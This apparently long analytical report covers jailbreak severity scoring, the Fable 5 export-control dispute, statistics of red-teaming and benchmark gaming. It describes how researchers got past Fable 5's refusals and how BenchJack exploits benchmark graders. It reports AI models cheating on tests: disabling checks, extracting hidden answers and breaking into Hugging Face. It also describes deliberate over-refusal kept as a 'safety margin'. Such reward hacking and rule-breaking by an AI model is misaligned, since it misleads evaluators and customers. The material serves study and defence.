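The sum of the four scores gives a provisional level, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives as examples a public prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many hacking tasks, which rates CJS-4, and a basic database attack from common tutorials, which rates CJS-0.

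Assessors can raise the provisional level but can't lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak has produced one very dangerous result, if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another unfixed flaw, or if nobody can fix it soon. By contrast, a flaw without a discrete fix is less likely to qualify for OpenAI's bounty. The rules differ because OpenAI is paying for reports that lead to fixes, while Anthropic is trying to measure danger.

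The ban on lowering a level should stop a developer from explaining away a bad result after the calculation. It gives less protection before the calculation, because the developer may also choose the four scores. For example, a zero for capability gain makes the result CJS-0 regardless of the other three scores.

Anthropic uses Log4Shell as an example. If a jailbroken model had found this vulnerability in December 2021, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been very large, because the attacker would have had a secret way into servers all over the world. A technique that found only this vulnerability would have scored 0 for breadth, but assessors could still have raised the level because of what it found. If a jailbroken model found Log4Shell today, the capability gain would be zero because every scanner already detects it, and the jailbreak would be CJS-0.

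The vulnerability itself still scores 10 on CVSS. The two results can differ because CVSS rates a weakness in software, while CJS rates what a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities.

If one company releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, this baseline moves, and similar jailbreaks of every other company's models are rated less severe even though attackers are better off than before. The lower rating correctly reflects how much one more jailbreak adds, but it is a poor guide to how much harm is likely.

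### The Fable 5 dispute

The draft scale grew out of a dispute between a company and a government over how severe one find was. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the public, with filters that blocked dangerous hacking requests and, deliberately, many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic calls these extra refusals a safety margin.

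On Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An official told Axios that the government spent hours early Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no details.

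At about 5:30 p.m. the White House sent a letter that put both models under export controls. Foreign nationals, including some of Anthropic's own staff, could no longer use them, even inside the United States. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

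Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty and now runs Luta Security. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the fixes.

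Moussouris thought this was ordinary defensive work, not a bypass. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls it a minor bypass and adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Security teams use such code to confirm that a flaw is real, but attackers can build on it. People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that the concerns centred on the model's ability to write such code (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*).

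Nobody seriously disputed that the behaviour was reproducible. The argument was about whether it was harmful and whether anyone could or should fix it.

Anthropic found that several models less capable than Fable 5, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that it asked for the exploit demonstration could produce it, even its own small Haiku 4.5. The company concluded that the technique had reached only into the safety margin. It distinguishes such minor jailbreaks from narrow harmful ones, which unlock one specific dangerous behaviour, and from universal ones.

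The comparison is strong evidence about what Amazon's researchers got out of the model. It comes from the company with the most to lose, but outsiders can repeat most of it because the other models were publicly available. In an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026), Moussouris supported Anthropic's view of the risk and said the company was not paying her. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the controls. By her account they had not read the report, so the letter is better evidence of their views on the government's order than of what the find was worth.

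The government explained its view less fully. CNAS quotes the administration as calling the source a "highly credible trusted partner". An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said none of this would have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. According to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, the report had convinced officials that jailbreaks opening up the model's more dangerous abilities would soon follow.

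Anthropic was therefore rating what the researchers had obtained, while officials were worried about what someone might obtain next. Because Fable 5 had Mythos's abilities behind its filters, a small gap in those filters could matter more than the same gap in Haiku 4.5, which has no comparable abilities. The comparison with weaker models doesn't address that concern. Officials also had some reason to doubt the filters. CNAS notes that, according to Anthropic's documentation, the UK AI Security Institute had built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days.

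But nothing in the published accounts of Amazon's technique suggests that it led to those more dangerous abilities. Cutting off every user's access to the model within hours was a drastic response to a fear about future jailbreaks. CyberScoop reported that Senator Mark Warner asked whether the motive was national security, given what he called the administration's open hostility toward Anthropic. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, presented the controls as temporary. He hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable to general release, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*.

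Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic says that government researchers at CAISI tested both the new safeguards and the old ones that had prompted the order, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to remove the behaviour would make the model worse for defenders, and Anthropic acknowledges that the new filter blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. The fix therefore probably did little to limit attackers, though it may have reassured the government.

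### Rating the find on two scales

The Amazon technique is hard to rate on Anthropic's draft scale. It needed little skill with language models, and Fortune (2026) published the three-word request at its centre, so it would score highly for discoverability. But the find is CJS-0 if assessors give it 0 for capability gain, whatever its other scores, and those scores could raise the level only if they give it 1. Anthropic drafted this rule just after arguing publicly that the technique gave attackers nothing new. The rule is still reasonable, and Amazon is among the companies working on the framework with Anthropic.

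CNAS proposed its own four axes on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. They overlap with Anthropic's but cover every kind of harm, not just hacking.

| Question about the jailbreak | Anthropic's draft | CNAS's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is the help it unlocks? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many requests does it work on? | Breadth | Universality |
| How many people could obtain it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
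| How much work does an attack still take? | Ease of weaponization | Partly covered by diffusion |
| Does it keep working through a long task? | No separate axis | Depth |

Depth is a useful addition because a jailbreak that holds through a long agent task can let an attacker use the agent to do the work, while one that works for a single answer provides only advice. The CNAS axes have no numbers attached, though, so two assessors could describe a jailbreak the same way and still disagree about how urgent it is.

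The proposals differ more on who does the rating. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and then rate its severity. In June, that would have produced the comparison with weaker models before the order instead of two weeks after it. It would also have left the rating to a government that Warner suspected of bias against the company.

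### When developers mark their own tests

For now, developers mostly grade reports themselves. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) object that the grading rubrics are often not public. One company may give a flaw its top severity rating while another considers it minor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that developers have a reason to understate severity, because they like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testing.

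Anthropic's rules for its biology bounty support the complaint about secrecy. The company uses an internal rubric to judge how detailed and accurate the answers are. Participants also sign a confidentiality agreement, so someone who thinks Anthropic has wrongly rejected a jailbreak can't simply show it to another expert.

The complaint about bias is harder to establish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave find jailbreaks themselves, so they would benefit from higher ratings. Gleave, who runs the testing non-profit FAR.AI, reports that developers listen to its findings but contest their severity. The developers may be acting out of self-interest, or they may honestly disagree, as Anthropic and the government did over Fable 5. Companies are also sometimes generous. In 2025, Anthropic paid contest winners more than it had advertised. Nobody can tell how common unfair rejections are without seeing the rejected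 reports, which is a good argument for letting someone independent see them.

Developers have a legitimate reason to keep part of a rubric secret, because a detailed marking scheme for questions about biological weapons could double as an answer key. But they can publish their general criteria, such as how many questions a jailbreak must get the model to answer and in how much detail, without revealing the answers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for enough detail that an expert in the field could tell whether a submission qualifies. They also want an independent expert to hear appeals. A company could overrule that expert only with its leadership's approval and would have to include each override in published statistics.

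At least one bounty programme already publishes its scoring formula. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* sets out a score from 0 to 10 in which 25% depends on the share of vendors affected, 15% on the share of models, 30% on the range of subjects and 30% on the output itself. It counts up to five vendors and 31 models. A jailbreak that works on only one model therefore can't score much above 6.5, even if that model is the most capable one available and does everything the attacker asks. This is a serious weakness, but because the formula is public, testers can at least see it and object.

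## What the number of finds says about safety

Even if every programme graded reports fairly and published the totals, the totals would be hard to interpret. A model with no accepted finds may be safe, or perhaps nobody competent tried to break it. A model with 30 may be less safe than its rivals or just better tested. Google's main bounty programme received 37% more bugs a month after it raised its rewards, but that isn't evidence that Google's software had got worse.

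### What to divide by

A count of finds means more when readers know how much effort the testers put in, how skilled they were, what access they had and what range of attacks they tried.

A January 2026 paper from Anthropic shows how much testing effort affects the number of finds. Testers of successive versions of the filters that guard Claude found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in an older version and one in the newest. (An attack counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.) But they sent about 695,000 queries to the older version and only 198,000 to the newest. The older version had 13 times as many finds, but its rate per thousand queries was less than four times as high (0.019 versus 0.005).

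Some of the remaining difference could be luck. If the two versions were equally strong and the 14 finds were spread randomly across all the queries, the newest version would have received one or none about 15% of the time. During the bounty, Anthropic also raised the top reward, replaced half the questions and gave testers sample questions with marking schemes. If these changes made testers more effective, as Anthropic intended, the filters improved by more than the rates suggest.

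The number of queries doesn't measure the testers' skill. Bounty hunters sent 569,000 queries to an intermediate version of the filters without finding a universal jailbreak. Experts working outside the bounty found some, but they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

Giving testers extra access can make a system look weaker than it would be in practice. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that outside testers could read the reasoning of the model that monitors for misuse, and could immediately see how the filters had labelled each prompt. Real attackers can't see either, so they would probably need longer to find the same jailbreaks. If testers with this access found no jailbreaks, that would be stronger evidence of safety than if ordinary users found none.

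OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 also show why the range of attacks matters. The company used more than 700,000 hours of AI chip time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. The best one it found let an attacker complete 10% of a set of hacking tasks. After further changes to the safeguards, that figure fell to 0%, but only for that one jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its own testing.

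### The rule of three

A test with no successes still limits how high the success rate is likely to be. Setting the chance that n independent tries all fail, (1 − p)^n, equal to 5% and solving for the success rate p gives roughly

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three. With no success in n independent tries, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the success rate.

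In the refund example, none of the final 40 attacks got any money out of the shop. The bound is 3/40, or 7.5%, so the count alone can't rule out an attack that works once in 14 tries. A better reason for confidence is that the shop's refund function checks the order record whatever the customer says. Developers can seldom say anything so definite about a model's own refusals, so they depend more on counts.

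Anthropic's testers made about 198,000 attempts on the newest filters, over an estimated 1,736 hours, without finding a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. The rule of three gives an upper bound on the success rate of 3/198,000, or about 1.5 in 100,000 attempts. Measured by time, the upper bound is about one success per 580 hours.

These bounds are less reassuring than they look because the attempts were not independent. A tester usually sends many similar queries while developing one idea, and a single query can't show that a jailbreak is universal. If a try is instead defined as one person working for 40 hours, 1,736 hours amount to about 43 tries, and the same clean record supports a bound of 7% rather than 1.5 in 100,000. Twenty attackers who each had a 7% chance would have about a 77% chance of at least one success between them.

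### Attackers who adapt

Even with a better unit, the larger problem is that the rule applies only to future tries of the same kind. A factory that tests 3,000 light bulbs picked at random can estimate an upper limit on its failure rate, because its customers will get bulbs from the same production line. Attackers don't pick their methods at random from those testers have already used. They can read what failed and look for something new. A new method may work nearly every time, and 198,000 failures with other methods are no evidence that it will fail.

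Anthropic's January result was a weaker guide to the risk by the end of February, even if nobody had changed the filters, because on 17 February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. CNAS says the technique made jailbreaks easier to find again, and mentions AISI's later successes against GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. OpenAI's account of the GPT-5.5 test does not name the method, so the technique may have contributed less to that success than CNAS implies.

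Developers also adapt their defenses, and each time they change the model or its filters, the earlier count of finds applies only to the previous version.

### Estimating the flaws nobody has found

When two teams test the same system separately, the overlap between their finds gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both have missed. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from ecology, where researchers use it to estimate animal populations.

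Suppose one team finds 20 flaws and another finds 15, with 6 in common. The second team found 6 of the first team's 20, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the flaws in the system, its 15 finds are 30% of the total, and the total is 50. In general,

estimated total = (first team's finds × second team's finds) / finds in common

Together the teams have found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 different flaws, so about 21 remain unseen.

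The estimate depends on several assumptions, and they fail in different directions.

| Assumption | How it can fail | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| The teams search independently | They use the same tools or published techniques | Too low |
| The teams search independently | They divide the system between them | Too high |
| All flaws are equally easy to find | Both teams find the obvious flaws and miss the subtle ones | Too low |
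| The flaws stay the same | The owner fixes the first team's finds before the second team starts | Too high |
| Someone matches the finds correctly | Two reports of one flaw count as different flaws | Too high |
| Someone matches the finds correctly | Two different flaws count as the same one | Too low |
| Every find is real | False reports get through, and the other team doesn't repeat them | Too high |

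Unequal difficulty can badly distort the estimate. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, 50 easy to find and 50 hard. Each team has a 60% chance of finding each easy flaw and a 10% chance of finding each hard one. On average, each team finds 35 flaws, and 18.5 of these are found by both, which gives an estimated total of 66. The teams would conclude that about 15 flaws remained undiscovered when the true number was about 48.

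When the overlap is small, the estimate can vary a lot by chance. If the original two teams had shared 4 finds instead of 6, the estimate would have been 75, and with 8 it would have been about 38.

When teams use similar techniques on an unchanged system, the estimate is best treated as a rough minimum. It is easier to apply to ordinary software than to a language model, because people can usually agree on whether two crashes have the same cause, whereas two jailbreaks may be the same trick in different words or may work for different reasons that nobody understands. A bounty programme that records duplicate reports has some of the necessary data, but the reports are not independent if the hunters have read the same blog post.

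### Why success rates often can't be compared

Researchers often summarise a test as an attack success rate. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many comparisons of these rates between studies are unsound. In their view, two rates are comparable if they estimate comparable quantities and each is a valid measurement. They give the example of a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on an old one. A higher survival rate on the new treatment would not show that it was better.

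One published study of jailbreaks reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for an established one on the same model. But the researchers generated only one answer to each harmful request with the established attack, while with their own they generated 392 and had the most promising one graded. If an attack works 1% of the time, 392 tries have about a 98% chance of producing at least one success.

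Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how well repetition alone works as an attack. They used Llama 2, an old model that had been one of the safest in a large comparison of 17 jailbreaks. They turned up the randomness of its answers and sent it harmful requests 50 times each, without a jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best jailbreak in the large comparison had reached 88% with about the same number of tries, and most of the others scored below 60%. The two studies used different graders, so their results aren't exactly comparable, but some sophisticated attacks may add little to simply repeating the request.

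The requests themselves can also make a model look unsafe. The "harmful" requests in the large comparison included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's rules and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two requests that were plainly allowed. A high success rate on such requests mostly shows that the model answers questions it is allowed to answer.

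Grader error can create a difference where none exists. In one example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on two systems each succeed 50% of the time, and the grader grades 80% of the answers from each correctly. Because it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. They want researchers to publish the grader's accuracy separately for each system and each attack. Readers can rarely correct for any of these problems unless the researchers logged every attempt in detail.

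Results from the same set of tests are more informative to compare than figures from unrelated papers. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's jailbreak tests for hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison would still exaggerate the improvement if OpenAI had picked attacks because they worked on older models, and it is weak evidence about attacks outside the set.

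### How long it takes to find a jailbreak

If testers break every system they try, the useful measure is how much work each system takes to break. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. AISI found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in both, as it had in every system it had tested. An expert took 10 minutes to find one in the earlier system and more than seven hours in the later one, roughly 40 times as long.

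The ratio compares two different kinds of work. In the first test, the expert only had to find and apply a publicly known weakness, while the second required a new jailbreak. The times are a fair guide to the difficulty an expert attacker faced in each case, but they don't show that the second system would resist an original attack 40 times as long as the first.

The time needed to jailbreak a model also varies greatly by subject. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives AISI figures of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, so a developer that quotes only its biology result will look much better than one that quotes an average. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack contest, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in robustness, and AISI thinks the developer's effort on defences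 matters far more.

OpenAI reported in April 2026 that AISI needed six hours of expert work to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the version it provided stopped AISI from checking the final set-up. The six-hour figure is for an earlier configuration, and the version released to the public may take longer to jailbreak. The figure also can't be compared directly with the seven hours from 2025, which concerned biology.

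The time one team takes to find a jailbreak is a very imprecise estimate of the average time. If jailbreaks turned up at random at a constant rate, one find after six hours would be consistent, at the 95% level, with an average of anything from under two hours to more than 200. Several teams working separately would narrow this range, at several times the cost. A team with only three days to test also can't discover that a jailbreak takes two weeks to find.

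The measured effort per find also depends on whose time is counted. The person who found the one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's newest filters reported spending 30 hours on it, but all the testers together spent 1,736 hours. The 30 hours are closer to what a talented or lucky attacker needs, while the 1,736 hours are closer to the total testing time a company needs for each find. An average taken only over successful testers leaves out everyone who gave up. Neither figure includes computing time, which matters more as attackers automate their searches.

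Six hours is not much for a criminal group that can hire an expert. An ordinary user would probably need far longer, and might lose their account first, because OpenAI can restrict or ban people whose activity repeatedly looks dangerous. But this protection weakens once someone publishes a working jailbreak, because the next attacker may need only minutes.

OpenAI now accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and aims to make them slow and expensive to find. AISI values such delays because they give defenders time to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. Delaying attackers is a more realistic goal than building a model nobody can break, and time-to-find measures progress towards it better than a count of finds.

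### The charge of "security theater"

Security theatre means precautions that make people feel safer without protecting them much. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed recent AI red-teaming exercises and the research literature. They found it unclear what red-teaming meant and what part it could play in regulation. They thought companies might use it effectively in private, but that presenting it as a "panacea for every possible risk" came close to security theatre.

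Microsoft's red team acknowledged this kind of scepticism in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* and answered with case studies from its own work. The case studies are good evidence that testers find real problems, but they don't address what a company may conclude when its testers stop finding them.

A better reply concedes the critics' main point, that a successful attack proves a flaw exists but no number of failed attacks proves a system has none, as Karger and Schell warned in 1974. Chouldechova and colleagues call red-teaming of this kind an "existence proof" and largely exempt it from their criticism, because the testers are looking for examples, not trying to measure anything. Majumdar and colleagues regard red-teaming as a small part of the set of tools AI safety needs. On this view, a company is putting on a show only if it treats a list of repaired flaws as proof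 that the product is safe.

Developers' claims have become more careful since 2024. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes breaking its hacking safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Anthropic and OpenAI now publish some of the effort behind their results, such as hours of human testing or computing time. AISI published principles for evaluating safeguards in February 2025 and added an example of a safety case three months later. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. To write one, a developer has to explain what its test results are supposed to prove.

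OpenAI has also published results that a company concerned only with its image would have left out. Its GPT-5.6 system card reports that AISI often developed jailbreaks within hours, that these jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact, and that AISI expects to find more like them. OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks AISI reported, and released the model.

In its accounts of AISI's work on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, OpenAI shows that the tests led to repairs, but it doesn't say how quickly testers would have had to find a jailbreak to delay the launch. Readers therefore can't tell whether the tests could have changed the decision to release. OpenAI argues that a jailbreak is only one step towards serious harm, and that other safeguards, such as monitoring accounts, stand in the way of the remaining steps. This is a reasonable argument, though those safeguards need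 testing as well.

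## Testing a measure compared with gaming it

Testers collect findings and success rates to learn about a system. Metric gaming, by contrast, is raising a score without improving what it is meant to measure. People and some AI systems do this, and it is called reward hacking when an AI system does it in training or on a task.

A tester and a cheat may do exactly the same thing. Suppose a coding test accepts any program that prints the word "passed". A researcher submits a program that prints the word and does nothing else, scores 100%, and sends the test's owner an explanation. A company submits the same program, scores 100%, and puts the number in an advertisement. Nobody could tell the two programs apart, but four things around them are different:

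- Permission: whether the owner of the system allowed the attempt.
- Disclosure: whether the person who used the loophole reported it promptly and in full.
- Gain: who benefits from the attempt, and whether the benefit depends on the loophole staying secret.
- Claim: whether anyone presents the resulting score as real.

Each of these usually leaves evidence that an outsider can check, such as a contract, a dated email, a payment or a press release. The hard cases are the ones where they conflict.

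### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns in monetary policy tended to break down once the authorities used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its best-known wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

A measure is usually a substitute for something harder to observe. A coding benchmark, for example, stands in for the ability to write good software. The score tracks that ability as long as nobody has a reason to raise it by other means. Once sales or investment depend on the score, people look for the easiest way to raise it, which may not be writing better software.

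Suppose a model honestly solves a share s of a benchmark's tasks and passes a share h of the remaining ones by cheating. Its score is

s + (1 − s)h

A model that solves 60% of tasks and never cheats scores 60%. A weaker model that solves 40% and passes half of the rest by cheating scores 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 70%, so a customer who goes by the score buys the weaker model. Cheating also reduces the reward for real progress. If a model cheats its way to a pass on a fraction h of the tasks it can't solve, each extra percentage point of honest solutions raises its score by only 1 − h points. For the weaker model, that is half a point, because it was already passing half of those tasks without solving them.

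Strathern's wording is a little too strong, because a measure can remain useful as a target if cheating takes more effort than doing the work. Attacking the measure is a good way to find out how much effort cheating takes.

### Breaking benchmarks on purpose

Benchmarks for AI agents are especially open to cheating because agents can change files, run programs and sometimes search the internet. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, a tool built at the University of California, Berkeley, that automatically looks for loopholes in these benchmarks.

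BenchJack uses a coding agent to read a benchmark's code and find where the grader relies on something the tested agent controls. It then checks for eight kinds of flaw that the researchers drew from past incidents, and writes an exploit designed to get the highest possible score without solving any task. The exploit has to run through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model during a normal evaluation. Imitating a cheating model this closely makes the result useful, but it also makes the result look the same as cheating.

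BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on all but AgentBench, where it stayed below 90% because the tasks vary more. In SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix 500 real software bugs, a nine-line file made every test report a pass. NetArena's public code contained 5,000 questions and their answers. Many WebArena tasks accepted any answer that contained the right number, so one reply listing every whole number from 0 to 999 could pass them.

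Most of the flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark, so the number of flaws is a poor measure of how misleading a benchmark can be. One flaw in how the grader receives its results can distort scores more than dozens of badly written questions.

The researchers then had a second coding agent patch the benchmarks. Almost all the original exploits stopped working, but when BenchJack attacked the patched versions, it often found new ones.

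| Benchmark | What agents do | Tasks the new exploit passed after patching |
|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | Apply coding skills | 79 of 88 (90%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix software bugs | 400 of 500 (80%) |
| NetArena | Answer questions about networks | 3,487 of 5,030 (69%) |
| SWE-bench Pro | Fix harder software bugs | 171 of 731 (23%) |
| OSWorld | Use a desktop computer | 29 of 369 (8%) |
| WebArena | Use websites | 52 of 812 (6%) |

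After three rounds of patching and attacking, no exploit worked on OSWorld or WebArena, and fewer than 10% of tasks in SWE-bench Pro and AgentBench were still open to cheating. Wang and colleagues found that patches worked best when the grader read data produced where the agent couldn't reach it. If the agent and the grader share a computer, the agent can usually alter the data the grader uses. The shop with the refund chatbot used the same solution when it moved the decision into code that no conversation could change.

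BenchJack is clearly a testing project by the four marks. The benchmarks are public code, so running a private copy needs little permission. The researchers published the flaws along with their attempts to fix them, and they presented the near-perfect scores as proof that the benchmarks were broken. They gained a paper, but its value doesn't depend on anyone believing the scores. They also acknowledge that someone could use the tool to cheat on public leaderboards.

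The coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 had a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but it got about a quarter of its correct answers by looking up the real fix in the project's history. Without those answers, it would have scored about 61%. The developer may not have known, but customers who relied on the higher score would have been misled either way. A developer can make a false claim like this in good faith if it publishes a score without checking how the model got it.

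A score can also be badly wrong when neither the model nor its developer has cheated. Kang (2025) reports in *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken* that an agent that did nothing beat OpenAI's o3-mini on the TAU-bench benchmark.

### Models that cheat without being asked

BenchJack shows how a model could cheat, but Wang and colleagues say they haven't shown models using these exploits in ordinary evaluations. In 2025, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, searched its old evaluation records for actual cheating. Hamin and Edelman, who work there, say an AI tool read the transcripts and people then checked each successful case.

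On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, models found answers or walkthroughs online in 0.3% of the records. On SWE-bench Verified, they looked up newer versions of the code in 0.1% and disabled checks or wrote code to suit the tests in 0.2%. The highest rate, 4.8%, came from CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, which asks a model to attack a server through one particular vulnerability. Some models instead overwhelmed the server until it stopped responding, and the grader counted that as success. These rates are minimums because the tool may have missed cases.

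Attempts were much more common than successes. CAISI found that every model it checked had tried at least once to guess the answer to a Cybench puzzle, but none of the guesses succeeded.

BenchJack could pass nearly every task in SWE-bench Verified by cheating, while the models in CAISI's records cheated on roughly 1 in 300. A large loophole therefore doesn't prove that past scores were false. Small rates of cheating can still matter when models' scores are close. All five cases CAISI found of code written to suit the tests came from OpenAI's o4-mini, and five tasks are worth about one percentage point on a benchmark of about 500. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, points out that such loopholes effectively penalise models that follow the intent of the instructions.

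*Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which gives agents opportunities to take shortcuts in long tasks, measured cheating rates from 0% to 13.9% across 13 models. Since CAISI's study, cheating has become common enough to ruin at least one important measurement.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure, as METR normally does, gave an estimate of 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, and excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR published all three figures and said that none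 was a robust measurement. This was the right way to report them, since nobody knew how much of the score reflected the model's ability to do the tasks without cheating.

Cheating on a test can cause harm beyond making the score unreliable. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to a hacking benchmark, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026).

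### Four human cases

Volkswagen's diesel scandal is a clear case of gaming a measure. From 2009 the company sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as a steering wheel that didn't move. The pollution controls worked fully during the test but much less on the road. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Volkswagen installed it without regulators' permission, hid it for years, presented the test results as genuine and profited from the sales.

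Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference in 2014 by measuring the exhaust of three diesel cars on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, had hired them to do the tests. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The researchers published their results, regulators pressed the company, and Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had used the software.

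The researchers didn't have Volkswagen's permission either, but they didn't need it, because measuring a car's exhaust on the road doesn't interfere with anything that belongs to the manufacturer. A lack of permission counts against someone only if they needed it. The researchers measured the same quantity in conditions the software didn't recognise, and the gap between the two results revealed the cheating. This method is useful well beyond cars. For example, a coding benchmark can do something similar with tests that the agent never sees.

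The dispute between Kraken, a cryptocurrency exchange, and CertiK, a security company, is a much harder case. In June 2024 a CertiK researcher reported a flaw that let Kraken's customers credit their accounts with money they had never deposited. Kraken's bug bounty rules required testers to take no more than they needed to prove a flaw and to return it at once. According to Kraken, a $4 credit to one account had been enough to prove the flaw, but CertiK's people then withdrew nearly $3 million and did not fully describe those withdrawals in the report. Kraken also said that CertiK's people refused to return the money until Kraken estimated how much damage the flaw could have done, which Kraken called extortion.

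CertiK said it was testing whether large withdrawals would set off Kraken's alarms, and that none did for several days. It also said it had never asked for a bounty, and accused Kraken of threatening CertiK employees and demanding repayment of the wrong amount without providing a repayment address. CertiK returned the money, except for a small amount lost to fees, within days of the dispute becoming public.

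Kraken's rules allowed testers to withdraw only as much as they needed to prove a flaw, so CertiK's withdrawals of $3 million were outside the rules even if its explanation is entirely true. It is reasonable to test whether an exchange notices a loss of that size, and CertiK did report the flaw and return the money. But a tester who wants to check whether the alarms work can first ask for a larger limit and arrange for someone at the exchange to know about the test.

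Uber treated an extortion demand as if it were legitimate security testing. In 2016 two hackers downloaded data on 57 million passengers and drivers and demanded money. Uber paid them $100,000 through its bug bounty program, which normally paid no more than $10,000, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. Uber told the public about the breach a year later, under a new chief executive. Both hackers pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit extortion. In 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime.

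The owner approved the hackers' actions only after the theft and paid them to keep quiet, although on paper they had permission and had reported the flaw. Permission is good evidence of testing only if the owner gives it before the attempt, and disclosure to an owner who wants to hide the problem does little to help the people whose data was stolen.

The curl project ended its bug bounty because of junk reports. It had invited anyone to look for flaws, and the senders reported immediately to the right place, but the flaws they described didn't exist. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, said that fewer than one in 20 reports in 2025 was genuine. Some senders were probably gambling that a plausible report might earn a reward, and others may have sincerely believed an AI tool's output. The volunteers who read the reports couldn't easily tell the two kinds apart, and both took them the same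 time. Ending the bounty removed the incentive to gamble without requiring anyone to judge a sender's motives.

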